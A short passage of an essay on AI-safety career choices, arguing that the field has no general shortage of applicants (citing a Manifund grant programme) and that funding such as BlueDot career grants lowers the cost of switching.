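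There is also no general lack of people who want to do the work. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme run by Manifund, gave its $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Some of the others may have been good but missed out because the money ran out, and some may have had weak projects. Even if the field lacks a few experienced people, that wouldn't mean it urgently needs every machine-learning researcher.

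The extra money also reduces the researcher's sacrifice. If a funder paid him well, he might lose little or no income, so he would have less excuse for refusing work that only he could do. For most jobs, he would still be free to choose another way of helping. He can find out whether anyone would fund the switch before he resigns, since applying for a BlueDot career grant takes about 45 minutes and BlueDot replies in 12 days on average.
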